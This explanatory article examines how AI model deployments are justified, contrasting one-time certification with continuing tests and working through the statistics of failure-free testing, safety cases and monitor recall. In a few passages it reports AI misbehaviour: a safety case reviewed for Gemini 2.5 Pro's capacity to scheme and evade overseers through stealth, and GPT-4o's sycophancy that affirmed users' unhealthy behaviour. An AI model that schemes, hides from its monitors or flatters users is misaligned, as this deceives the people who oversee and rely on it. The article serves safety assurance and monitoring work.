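# Continuing tests or certification: what should justify deploying an AI model

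## What does it mean to justify a deployment by certification or by continuing tests?

A deployment decision determines who may use an AI model, for which tasks, and with which tools and permissions. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) use "deployment" both for releasing a system to certain users and for applying it to certain real-world tasks. A firm that gives its own staff access to a model has therefore deployed it, even without a public launch.

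The decision to deploy an AI model rests on a claim that it is safe enough for its intended use, and there are two broad ways to support that claim. Under certification, someone examines a finished product against fixed criteria and decides, once, that people may use it. Under continuing tests, the developer or a regulator keeps testing and monitoring the model after release, and the results can narrow, suspend or end the permission to deploy. Medicine, aviation and road transport use both, usually together. The choice is harder for AI, partly because developers replace their models so often and a single model may receive an almost unlimited variety of requests.

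### What a safety claim has to contain

A safety claim states that a particular model, in a particular use, causes a particular kind of failure no more often than a given rate. For example, an imaginary company wants to release a language-model assistant with access to its customer records. The assistant will handle 1 million interactions a day. A serious failure is an unauthorised, irreversible change to a record, and the company claims that this happens at most once in 100,000 interactions. It has run 30,000 test interactions, chosen to be representative of real use, and seen no serious failures.

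If any of those details is missing, nobody can check the claim. The model version matters because test results describe the version that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, in *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), points out that today's developers train a model, freeze it, evaluate it and then deploy it. By the Initiative's account, an evaluation stays valid until the next update because the frozen model doesn't learn from its users. After the update, the company's 30,000 tests are of the previous version.

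The operating context (the users, tools, permissions and conditions of use) matters just as much. The same model can commit the serious failure if it has permission to delete records, but not if it can only read them. The kind of failure must be specified because an assistant may get opening hours wrong every day without damaging a record.

Unless the claim states a failure rate, people can argue either that one bad interaction refutes it or that it means nothing. The unit also matters. At this company's volume, one failure in 100,000 interactions is 10 a day, or about 3,650 a year, and a manager who hears the daily count may well decide differently than one who hears the rate. If traffic doubles, the claim stays true, but the number of failures each day doubles.

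### Safety cases

People in safety-critical industries often write their justification as a safety case, which Buhl and colleagues describe as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. A safety case is a type of assurance case, which the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2011) say should include a top-level claim, systematic argument, evidence and explicit assumptions. The developer normally writes the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a board or regulator uses it to decide whether the system may be deployed. Everyone presumes the system is unsafe unless the argument shows otherwise.

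A safety case must also address outcomes. A developer that shows it used the best available tests or followed its own safety policy must also explain why doing so keeps the risk acceptable. Buhl and colleagues sketch an illustrative case whose objective is to keep the probability of an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 1 in 10 million per year. It covers a model available to anyone with a free online account, with a margin for some further training and for one year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

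The argument for the record-keeping assistant might be that its test result carries over to real use because the test interactions resembled real ones, the testers would have noticed any unauthorised change, and the company will release exactly the model it tested. A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the claim, the evidence or the inference from one to the other. For example, the test set might have contained no customers who tried to trick the assistant, or 30,000 interactions might be too few for a claim about 1 in 100,000.

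Google DeepMind's published safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how easily a claim can become vague. It argues that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant the language model alone or also its tools, memory and guardrails. "Internal deployment" could have meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold: losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They found no numbers for the remaining risks and no account of what observed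 behaviour would invalidate the case.

The reviewers had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the case had informed the model's release or was only exploratory research. Still, they judged it unusually explicit for a public safety justification of a frontier model.

A safety case is still not a guarantee. Buhl and colleagues report that critics think safety cases create false assurance, since an adequate one is very hard to write and hard to review. There is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Their more modest use is to open an argument to criticism by other people, as Barrett and colleagues did with theirs.

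### Truth, warrant and permission to act

People arguing over whether to release a model often conflate three questions: whether the safety claim is true, how well the evidence and argument support it, and whether that support is enough to act on.

Whether the claim is true depends on how the assistant behaves in use, which perhaps nobody knows. Suppose the real rate is 2 serious failures in 100,000 interactions, twice what the company claims. If failures occur independently, 30,000 tests would still produce no failures about 55% of the time. The company could easily have the same clean record, and make the same argument from it, even though its claim was false. A company that tested nothing could also make a true claim by luck.

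Warrant, a term from the theory of knowledge, is the support that evidence and argument give a claim. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, follow the philosopher Alvin Plantinga in treating warrant as a matter of degree and as distinct from truth. They apply the idea to single recommendations from language models, not to deployment, and they measure warrant by scope. A recommendation has more warrant if it remains supported when someone fills in the details of the situation, and still more if it also remains supported in related situations.

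Safety evidence can also support a narrow claim more strongly than a broad one. Barrett and colleagues examined DeepMind's tests of stealth, the ability to act without overseers noticing. They judged that the results moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. A developer who cites the results for the broader claim is treating it as if it had the same support as the narrower one.

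How much support a claim needs before anyone acts on it depends on what happens if the claim is wrong. Barrett and colleagues set the rigour they expected according to how bad the harm could be, how widely the system would meet hazardous situations, and how far people could control it. On that approach, the company's 30,000 clean tests might be plenty for an assistant that drafts changes for a clerk to approve, but far too few for one that writes to the records directly. Someone also has to decide, and answer for, whether 10 ruined records a day is acceptable in return for the service, which is a value judgement that more testing can't settle.

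Confusing evidence about a model's safety with justification for deploying it leads to errors on both sides. Developers can be tempted to treat "We found no failures" as permission to deploy, when it is only a report of evidence. The objection "You have not shown that it is safe" challenges the justification for deployment, but it isn't by itself a reason to think the model is dangerous.

### Between a single certificate and constant testing

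Certification has a settled meaning outside AI. *Attestation*, a glossary entry from the European data-infrastructure project Gaia-X, reproduces the international standard's wording and defines attestation as issuing a statement, based on a decision, that specified requirements have been shown to be met. The companion entry, *Certification*, defines certification as attestation by a third party. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines a third party as a person or organisation that is independent of the provider and has no interest in using the product. For the contrast with continuing tests, the timing of the decision matters more than the independence of whoever makes it. A developer's own sign-off before launch is also a one-time decision, though the standard's term for that is a declaration.

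A certificate shows that a system has met certain requirements, but somebody still has to argue that meeting them keeps failures below the stated rate. Suppose the assistant was required to complete 30,000 representative interactions without a serious failure, and did. It would earn its certificate, but the claim that its rate of serious failures is below 1 in 100,000 would still need to be justified.

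Certificates can expire and carry conditions. The 2020 edition of the standard added "expiry" to its defined terms. The 2004 edition, as quoted by PTB, Germany's national metrology institute, already described systematically repeating assessments as the basis for keeping a statement of conformity valid. The EU's AI Act uses both expiry and repeated assessment. In the Act's original text, as given on the European Commission's *Article 44* page, certificates last at most five years for AI systems covered by Annex I (roughly, AI in products that EU safety law already regulates) and four years for those under Annex III (a list of high-risk uses), and renewal requires a re-assessment. The notified body, an independent organisation authorised to carry out such checks, must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate if the system stops meeting the requirements and the provider does not correct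 it in time.

EU certificates for medical devices are even closer to continuing tests. They also last five years, and according to the industry association COCIR's guidance, *Re-certification under the MDR and IVDR* (2025), the renewal review mainly covers changes since the last certificate and experience with the product since it went on sale. Between renewals, the manufacturer has annual audits of its quality management and additional unannounced audits, as the Swedish notified body RISE describes in *Surveillance and post-certification monitoring activities*.

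Some engineers have gone further and linked the safety argument to data from the running system. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, calls this pattern "continuous recertification", in which monitoring of the live system prompts engineers to update the evidence and reevaluate safety when conditions change. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) offers templates that link each safety claim to live measurements, and uses a government system for evaluating tenders as its case study. It presents the templates as a foundation and lists keeping safety cases up to date at scale among the unsolved problems.

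By this stage the two approaches look much alike. One practical difference is how long permission lasts without new evidence. A five-year certificate with no surveillance requirement remains valid for the full five years, whereas permission based on continuing tests loses its justification when the testing stops.

Continuing tests still require a decision much like certification. Monitoring of real use can begin only after someone decides to give the first users access, and they have to make that decision using the evidence available beforehand.

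### Evidence that arrives after the decision

The central difficulty for both approaches is that the evidence needed to settle a safety claim comes mostly from the use that the claim is meant to justify. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) describe this problem for self-driving vehicles in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*. The safety of these vehicles stays very uncertain until operation demonstrates it. They suggest that a developer start with a smaller claim than a long-run accident rate, such as a 90% probability that its fleet's self-driving functions will cause no accident over the next year. That claim would justify limited operation, and if the operation goes well, it would support a larger claim.

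Aircraft certification may already work this way. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, note that flight tests before certification might provide about 1,000 flights, while all the aircraft of one type may make 100 million to 1 billion flights over their lifetime. They suggest that certifiers initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying, and that service experience then supports the next period with a larger fleet. They offer this as an explanation of existing practice, and propose to check whether the numbers support it and whether certifiers agree that it describes what they do.

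The assistant's 30,000 tests amount to about 43 minutes of its expected traffic. At 95% confidence, its failure rate could still be as high as roughly 1 in 10,000, ten times the claimed limit. If that were the true rate, the assistant would make about 100 irreversible changes to customers' records on its first full day of service. That day would also produce far more evidence than all the testing before release, if the company noticed the failures.

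Starting with 10,000 interactions a day would give the company time to find the first failure and stop, though each interaction would be just as likely to fail. The company would expect about one ruined record a day. At full traffic, the first ruined record would come after about a quarter of an hour on average, and dozens more would follow before anyone had finished investigating it.

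## How much can testing before release establish?

The company with the record-keeping assistant could have worked out before launch how little its 30,000 clean tests ruled out. Suppose the assistant commits a serious failure in a fraction p of interactions, and the result of one trial has no bearing on the next. A single trial passes with probability 1 − p, so n trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a completely clean record would have only a 5% chance:

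(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, the solution is about p = 3/n, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 30,000 clean trials, that gives 1 in 10,000. The company claims 1 in 100,000, so it would need about 300,000 clean trials at the same confidence.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, a test of that length would turn up at least one failure at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this assistant's failure rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.

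A good product can also fail a long test. An assistant that failed once in a million interactions, a tenth of the claimed rate, would have about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300,000 trials. The company could plan a test that allows one failure, but it would then need about 470,000 trials to establish the same bound.

Running this many trials is feasible for an AI model. At the expected traffic, the assistant would handle 300,000 interactions in about seven hours. Checking the results is probably more work, because someone has to determine after every trial whether any record changed that shouldn't have. Testing before release can establish a claim as modest as this one, provided the trials meet the assumptions behind the arithmetic.

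### When trials are worth less than they seem

Only independent trials count in the formula. Suppose the company's testers wrote 300 scenarios and reworded each one 100 times, and all the rewordings of a scenario pass or fail together. The company then has 300 independent trials instead of 30,000, and its upper bound is 1 in 100.

Real tests are rarely that repetitive, but milder correlation matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier results in which small departures from independence significantly affected a cautious assessment. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports that if an assessor allows for correlation and always takes the most pessimistic view consistent with the evidence, more clean tests can eventually lower their confidence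 in a bound. This can happen because a very long clean run is also consistent with the tests repeating one result. The effect disappears if there is a real chance that the system has no faults.

The trials also have to resemble real use. If 1 interaction in 100 comes from someone trying to trick the assistant, and nobody tried to trick it during testing, the company has learned nothing about how the assistant handles such attempts. The overall failure rate could be about 1 in 100 however many ordinary interactions the company tests. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) made a similar point about conventional software, noting that an operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers at the time had no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in a different one.

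### One failure in a billion hours

Some safety requirements are so strict that even failure-free trials would provide little evidence that a system meets them. The best-known comes from civil aviation, where catastrophic failure conditions must occur less than once in a billion hours of operation. By the 3/n rule, an engineer would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or roughly 340,000 years, to support that figure. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that even at the required rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

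Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system allowed to fail with probability 1 in a billion over a ten-hour flight, or about 1 in 10 billion per hour. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear when testing one copy. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems would rarely allow more than ten copies.

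The test time needed depends on how often the software has to act, so some systems can be tested in a practical amount of time. Butler and Finelli calculated the test time for the same requirement, assuming each test takes a tenth of a second. A flight-control system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing, while a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days. They warned that the tester must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

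Computers have become much cheaper since then. When Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they accepted that engineers could now simulate very extensive testing. The doubt is then about the test equipment, including the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether the software behaved correctly. If the oracle misses a certain kind of failure, running more trials will not reveal it.

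Some proposed claims about AI involve risks too small to measure directly by testing. Buhl and colleagues' illustrative safety case limits the chance of a mass-casualty event to 1 in 10 million per year. Direct evidence for that limit would require about 30 million years of representative deployment without such an event. A developer who makes a claim like this must be relying mostly on something other than the number of trials without a failure.

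Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what an observer should expect after a clean run. If the observer starts with no view about the failure rate, and the software has run for a time t₀ without failing, the chance that it runs for a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a period without failure, there is a 50% chance of getting through another period of the same length without one, and about a 9% chance of getting through one ten times as long. After 30,000 tests with no serious failure, the assistant would have a 50% chance of running for its first 43 minutes at full traffic without one, and about a 3% chance of getting through the first day.

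An observer who already had good reason to trust the software would expect it to do better, but most of the extra confidence would come from that reason. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the software must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the testers have time for only 1,000 hours. A test without failures would satisfy an observer only if they had already put the chance of the software lasting a million hours at about 46%, so the test would raise their estimate by only about four percentage points.

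### Repairs, good practice and second versions

Developers don't normally run a test and leave the faults in. They fix what they find, and reliability-growth models estimate how good the program has become from the lengthening gaps between failures. Littlewood and Strigini thought that these models could give accurate predictions for modest targets. Their own example, from the testing of a command and control system, shows why strict targets are harder:

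| Failures so far | Total running time on test | Estimated mean time to next failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total running time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first, so developers remove them first. The remaining faults are harder to find, and fixing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

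Butler and Finelli extrapolated this process to aviation's requirements, using failure data from an earlier experiment. In one program the failure probability per input had fallen from 0.98 after the first repair to below 0.001 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The estimates for the six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

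Each repair may also introduce a new fault. The only way Littlewood and Strigini could see to gain high confidence that it hadn't was to run the repaired program for a long time without failure. An AI developer who retrains a model to remove a bad behaviour has the same problem, probably in a worse form, because retraining can change behaviours that have little to do with the one being removed.

Good engineering practice may also give confidence in a product, but a development method's good record gives less support than people may expect. If a method has produced a sufficiently reliable product n times out of n, and there is no other evidence about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance of success next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 11/12, leaving about an 8% chance that the next product will not be reliable enough. This estimate also assumes that the next project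 is like the previous ones, and they knew of no convincing measure of similarity between software projects.

Engineers can also have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion. But programmers make similar mistakes, and some inputs are difficult for every team. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Testing can expose shared failures when they are common, but if they happened once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would most likely miss them.

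The company might have a second language model approve every change that the assistant proposes, which could well make the service safer. But multiplying the two models' failure rates to estimate how often both would fail assumes that requests that fool the first model are no more likely than others to fool the second. The company would need evidence for that assumption.

Combining different kinds of evidence helps, though Littlewood and Strigini didn't expect a dramatic improvement. In 1993 they concluded that no method then existed for validating ultra-high dependability in systems that rely on complex software. Some readers took this as a fixed numerical limit, often citing a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 per demand. Littlewood and Strigini replied in 2011 that they had not claimed this. The limit depends on the system, the evidence available about it, and what is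 known about similar systems, and it changes with technology. A protection system with a few lines of code and no operating system, for example, is very different from an air traffic control network.

Some people still read the 1993 paper as setting a fixed limit. In a February 2025 mailing-list exchange, one contributor wrote that the paper had ruled out using statistics to establish in advance that software meets any of the four standard safety levels except the lowest. Jones (2025), in *FOSDEM talk by Paul Sherwood*, disputed that account.

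Littlewood and Strigini also rejected other people's argument that regulators were right to certify software without a demonstration, since nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours. If the evidence falls short, they said, society can decline to deploy the system, deploy it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less strict requirement at first. They wanted people who chose the last option to treat it as a decision about acceptable risk.

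### Confidence that there is no fault at all

Aircraft fly with certified software and have a very good safety record, so the developers must have some useful evidence, even if it can't be billions of hours of testing. In their 2011 reply, Littlewood and Strigini suggested that good practice supports a probability that the software has no faults, rather than a particular failure rate, because careful specification, review and proof are meant to keep faults out altogether.

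Rushby and colleagues turned this idea into a theory of aircraft software certification. DO-178C, the guidance that developers of such software follow, sets 71 objectives for the most critical level, 69 for the next, then 62 and 26. The objectives are mostly checks on requirements, code and the links between them. According to the theory, meeting more of them gives certifiers more confidence that the software contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. It is hard to see how meeting two more objectives could instead turn one failure rate into another.

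If P is the probability that the software has no such fault, and q is its probability of failing on any one flight if it does have one, the chance of n flights without failure is

P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ

Software without a relevant fault never fails in the relevant way, however long it runs, so the first term stays the same as n grows. If P is 0.9, there is at least a 90% chance of no such failure in a thousand flights or in a billion. Reaching 90% for just 10,000 flights from a failure rate alone would require showing that the rate is no higher than about 1 in 100,000, which takes some 300,000 trials without a failure.

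That still leaves a 10% chance that there is a fault, which could be serious. *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) points out that few people would accept a 10% chance that the software fails on 1 flight in 100. Flight tests help because a fault that serious would probably show up in the first few hundred flights.

Nobody knows what q would be, so Strigini and Povyakalo look for the value that gives the worst forecast. After a flights without failure, Bayes' rule puts the chance of surviving b more at

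[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵃ⁺ᵇ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵃ]

If q is close to 1, the test flights would almost certainly have exposed the fault. If q is close to 0, the fault is unlikely to matter in the next b flights. The worst value is somewhere in between, where the fault is rare enough to have stayed hidden and common enough to appear soon. For 1,000 clean flights followed by 1,000 more, with P at 0.9, it is about 1 failure in 1,400 flights. Working out the worst case for other values gives these chances of avoiding any failure:

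| Initial probability of no relevant fault | As much exposure again | 10 times as much | 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.905 |
| 0.99 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.991 |

An observer using Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with no prior confidence in the design, would give about 0.5, 0.09 and 0.01 for the same three periods. With an initial probability of 0.9, the forecast never falls below 0.9. The clean record mostly affects the forecast for the near future. For a period 100 times as long as the record, the forecast depends almost entirely on the confidence people had before the first flight.

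This is why a small fleet and a short first period make sense. If the aircraft complete another 1,000 flights safely, the record has doubled, and the same calculation gives a 97% chance for the next 2,000. Rushby's *Indefeasible Assurance* mentions the alternative of grounding the fleet to fix problems, as happened with the Boeing 787.

The weak point is estimating P, the probability that the software has no fault. Even if meeting 71 objectives makes software more trustworthy, it doesn't follow that P is 0.9. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers how many systems out of 100 that met a given group of objectives might ever fail from a related fault, or counting systems that have run for years without such a failure. They acknowledged weaknesses in both methods. Strigini and Povyakalo add that engineers don't widely collect evidence on how well their development methods work, and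 that a product that has never failed might still contain a fault nobody has triggered.

Their method needs the assessor to supply only P and the clean record. Salako and Muhammad have since extended this kind of reasoning to let an assessor give probabilities for several ranges of failure rate, such as a 50% chance that the rate is below 1 in a million and a 40% chance that it is between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The extended method finds the most pessimistic forecast that fits those beliefs and the test results, which can include some failures.

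In Strigini and Povyakalo's version, a single relevant failure ends the argument, because it shows that the software has a fault and P is therefore zero. They regard this as a strength, since engineers who find a design fault in a supposedly fault-free system normally stop and reconsider. It suits language models less well, because everyone expects them to make some mistakes.

### When the certificate may be wrong

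A person boarding a new type of aircraft usually knows that it has a certificate, but not whether the analysis behind the certificate was right. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk to the dependability working group of the computing federation IFIP, gives a simple example. Suppose that 90% of newly certified types have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, and the other 10% are much worse, at 1 in 100. The risk on a flight in a new type is then at most about

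0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

That is 10,000 times the certified figure. Strigini chose the 10% for illustration, not as an estimate of how many aircraft types are dangerous. His argument doesn't depend on analysts being dishonest, since even the best can't be completely certain of a claim like 1 in 10 million.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, conclude that greater confidence in a claim can reduce risk more than a stricter claim does. If certifiers are 99% confident in a claim of 1 in a billion, and the rate might be 1 in 1,000 if the claim is wrong, the initial risk is about 1 in 100,000. Almost all of that risk comes from the possibility that the claim is wrong. Tightening the claim to 1 in a trillion, with the same 99% confidence, would therefore leave the initial risk practically unchanged, while becoming 99.9%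 confident would cut it to about a tenth.

AI developers have a similar choice. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) contrasts a claim that a system poses no cyber risk with a claim that harm above a certain size has at most a stated probability. The second claim is weaker, but developers may be able to be more confident in it. It could be more useful in the first months of a deployment, when most of the risk comes from the possibility that the safety argument is wrong.

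A fallback argument also helps. Strigini gives the example of an analyst who claims a rate of 1 in 10 million but can show, from other facts, that the rate is no worse than 1 in 10,000 even if the main claim fails. In his aircraft example, that would reduce the initial risk from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000. Pre-release tests can provide such a fallback. Suppose the assistant's developers are 90% confident, based on its design, in their claim of 1 in 100,000. If the claim is wrong, their 30,000 clean tests are still evidence that the rate is below about 1 in 10,000. If that bound is treated as certain, which is slightly generous, they should plan for up to about 19 ruined records on a full day, compared with up to 10 if the claim were certain.

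Safe operation then lowers the risk estimate slowly. Bishop and colleagues calculate that someone who starts with 80% confidence in an accident rate of 1 in 100,000 needs 1,000 accident-free uses before they can believe the rate is even as low as 1 in 10,000.

### What a certificate adds to the trials

A certificate based only on passing a fixed number of trials adds little to the trials. The main thing certification can add is evidence about how people designed and built the system, which can cover situations that no tester tried. If a certifier inspects the assistant's database account and confirms that it can't delete anything, no request can delete data through that account, even one that nobody has thought of.

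This works best for simple parts. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini recommended putting safety-critical functions into separate, simple subsystems, partly because engineers can examine them more thoroughly. They also described how UK nuclear industry guidelines limited reliance on software. The guidelines never assumed a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 per demand for safety-critical software, which led designers to provide separate and redundant safety mechanisms.

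The company could take the same approach by saving the old version of every record before the assistant changes it. Because a serious failure has to be irreversible, one could then occur only if the saving mechanism also failed. That mechanism might be a few hundred lines of ordinary code, which an independent engineer could read, test and perhaps prove correct. A probability of 0.9 that it has no relevant fault seems at least arguable. Nobody can currently examine a large language model's parameters in the same way and conclude that no request will ever lead it to make a bad change.

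Evidence about process can also support the assumptions behind the 3/n rule. An auditor can check who wrote the test scenarios, how the testers sampled customer requests, whether the developers had trained the model on the test questions, and whether the released version is the one that passed. A test result with no failures does not reveal problems with any of these. The company still has to run trials to find out how often the assistant makes unauthorised changes that a clerk can undo.

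## What can testing and monitoring after release establish?

After release, interactions are plentiful, but it is hard to find out which of them were failures. If the company with the record-keeping assistant noticed every failure, one day at full traffic with no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3 in a million by the 3/n rule, below the claimed 1 in 100,000. But a customer whose record the assistant has deleted may not find out for months, and even then the company may not hear about it.

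### Where the evidence comes from

The company could start by rerunning the same tests every week. Because the questions stay the same, a change in the score points to a change in the model or the software around it. But these tests can't reveal a failure that no question covers, and scores may rise simply because the questions ended up in the training data.

Good scores are also a poor guide to real use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by over 100 independent experts, calls this problem the "evaluation gap". In one experiment it cites, language models fine-tuned to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but did about as well on benchmarks as more reliable models. Another study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting found unsafe or ambiguous answers from models with strong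 benchmark results.

The company can also pay people to attack the assistant. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, cites a competition in which participants found over 60,000 exploits against the safeguards of 19 production systems. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often customers will encounter one, because the testers were looking for hard cases. The system may also be capable of worse behaviour than the testers find.

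Sampled audits, in which staff check a random selection of real interactions, give the most direct estimate of the failure rate, but they often miss rare failures. If the assistant fails once in 100,000 interactions, a sample of 10,000 will usually contain no failures. An automated monitor, often another language model, can check every interaction, but it may miss kinds of failure that its designers didn't foresee.

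Users notice some things that monitors miss, but their reports are a skewed sample. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-4) presents practitioners' views collected for NIST, the US standards institute. One participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when unhappy. Some failures, such as flattery, may even please users, who then have little reason to complain. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 reportedly missed GPT-4o's excessive sycophancy, a tendency to agree with and flatter people that led it to affirm some users' unhealthy behaviour.

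Incident databases gather reports from many companies, but a participant in the NIST workshops observed that the databases depend heavily on news coverage, which can come late. Researchers cited in the *Singapore Consensus* found that discussion of emotional dependence rose sharply on a ChatGPT forum nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported on it. Incident reports also rarely include a count of the interactions in which nothing went wrong, so researchers usually can't calculate a failure rate from them.

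### Allowing for missed failures

Monitor recall is the share of real failures that monitoring detects. If the assistant fails with probability p, and the company detects a failure with probability s, then each interaction produces a detected failure with probability p × s. After n interactions without a detection, the 3/n rule limits p × s, so the upper bound on the failure rate itself is about

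p = 3/(n × s)

A million interactions with no detections therefore support different bounds, depending on the recall:

| Monitor recall | Upper bound after 1 million interactions | Interactions needed to support 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 50% | 0.6 in 100,000 | 600,000 |
| 20% | 1.5 in 100,000 | 1.5 million |
| 5% | 6 in 100,000 | 6 million |
| 1% | 30 in 100,000 | 30 million |

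If monitoring catches 20% of failures, a first day without alerts is still compatible with a failure rate that would ruin 15 records a day. Monitoring would need to catch at least 30% of failures for one day without alerts to support the company's claim.

If the monitor's recall is unknown, a lack of alerts can't put a numerical limit on how many failures occurred. The assistant could ruin 1,000 records a day, and a monitor that caught one failure in 1,000 on average would still have about a 37% chance of raising no alerts all day. A company that can show only a minimum recall should use that minimum in the formula.

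Recall has to cover the whole monitoring process, including staff review. If the software flags 40% of failures and staff wrongly dismiss half of those flags, recall is 20%. Recall is also an average over different kinds of failure. A monitor may catch nearly every deleted record and almost no altered phone numbers, so its overall recall will drop if altered phone numbers become a larger share of failures.

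### How to measure recall

The company can estimate its monitor's recall by planting failures and counting how many it finds. Suppose it adds 100 unauthorised changes to a copy of its traffic, without telling the reviewers which they are, and the process catches 20. The best estimate of recall is 20%, but at 95% confidence it could be as low as about 14%. If recall is 14%, the upper bound on the rate of unauthorised changes after a day when the process finds none rises from 1.5 to about 2.2 in 100,000. The combined confidence is only guaranteed to be 90%, because the bound on recall and the bound from that day can each be wrong up to 5% of the time.

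The result applies to failures that resemble the planted ones. Engineers won't plant kinds of record corruption they have never imagined, and the monitor may be worst at finding those.

An independent audit avoids this problem by using real failures. Staff check a random sample of interactions without seeing the monitor's output, then calculate what share of the failures they found the monitor also flagged. If one interaction in 100,000 fails, they would have to check about 2 million to find 20 failures.

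Comparing two lists of detected failures takes less work than an audit. Suppose the monitor has caught 30 failures and customers have reported 20, with 12 on both lists. The monitor caught 12 of the customers' 20, so its recall seems to be 60%, and the total number of failures seems to be about 50. This assumes that the failures customers missed were no harder for the monitor to catch than the ones they reported. The lists would look the same if there were another 950 failures that neither could detect, but the monitor's recall would then be 3%. Audits have the same weakness if reviewers can't recognise a concealed failure when they review it.

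Audits can also correct a monitor's errors directly. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) scores every case automatically, has people audit some of them, and adds the average error found in the audits to the average score. The audited cases have to represent the rest, so when people check only 1% of cases, the range allowed for each correction is a hundred times as wide as when they check every case. This method may be good enough for estimating the share of helpful answers, but it is a poor way to find one ruined record in 100,000.

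### Checking the results every day

Suppose the company checks each evening whether the failure rate has risen above the rate it claimed, using an ordinary statistical test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. That 5% applies to a single check, planned in advance. For a normally distributed average checked at equal intervals as the data accumulate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five checks and 19% after ten. The chance keeps rising with further checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who keeps checking indefinitely is certain to get a false alarm.

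Checking the record repeatedly can also produce false reassurance. Suppose the true failure rate is exactly 1 in 100,000, and the company restarts its count after every failure. Each count has a 5% chance of reaching 300,000 interactions without a failure. After 14 starts, the company has probably had at least one such run, which appears to show a rate below 1 in 100,000. If the company instead counts only from launch, it can check the record as often as it likes and still use the bound, provided it stops relying on it after the first failure.

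One remedy is to spread the permitted error over all the looks. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how models work internally, allows an error probability at the nth look of

δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²)

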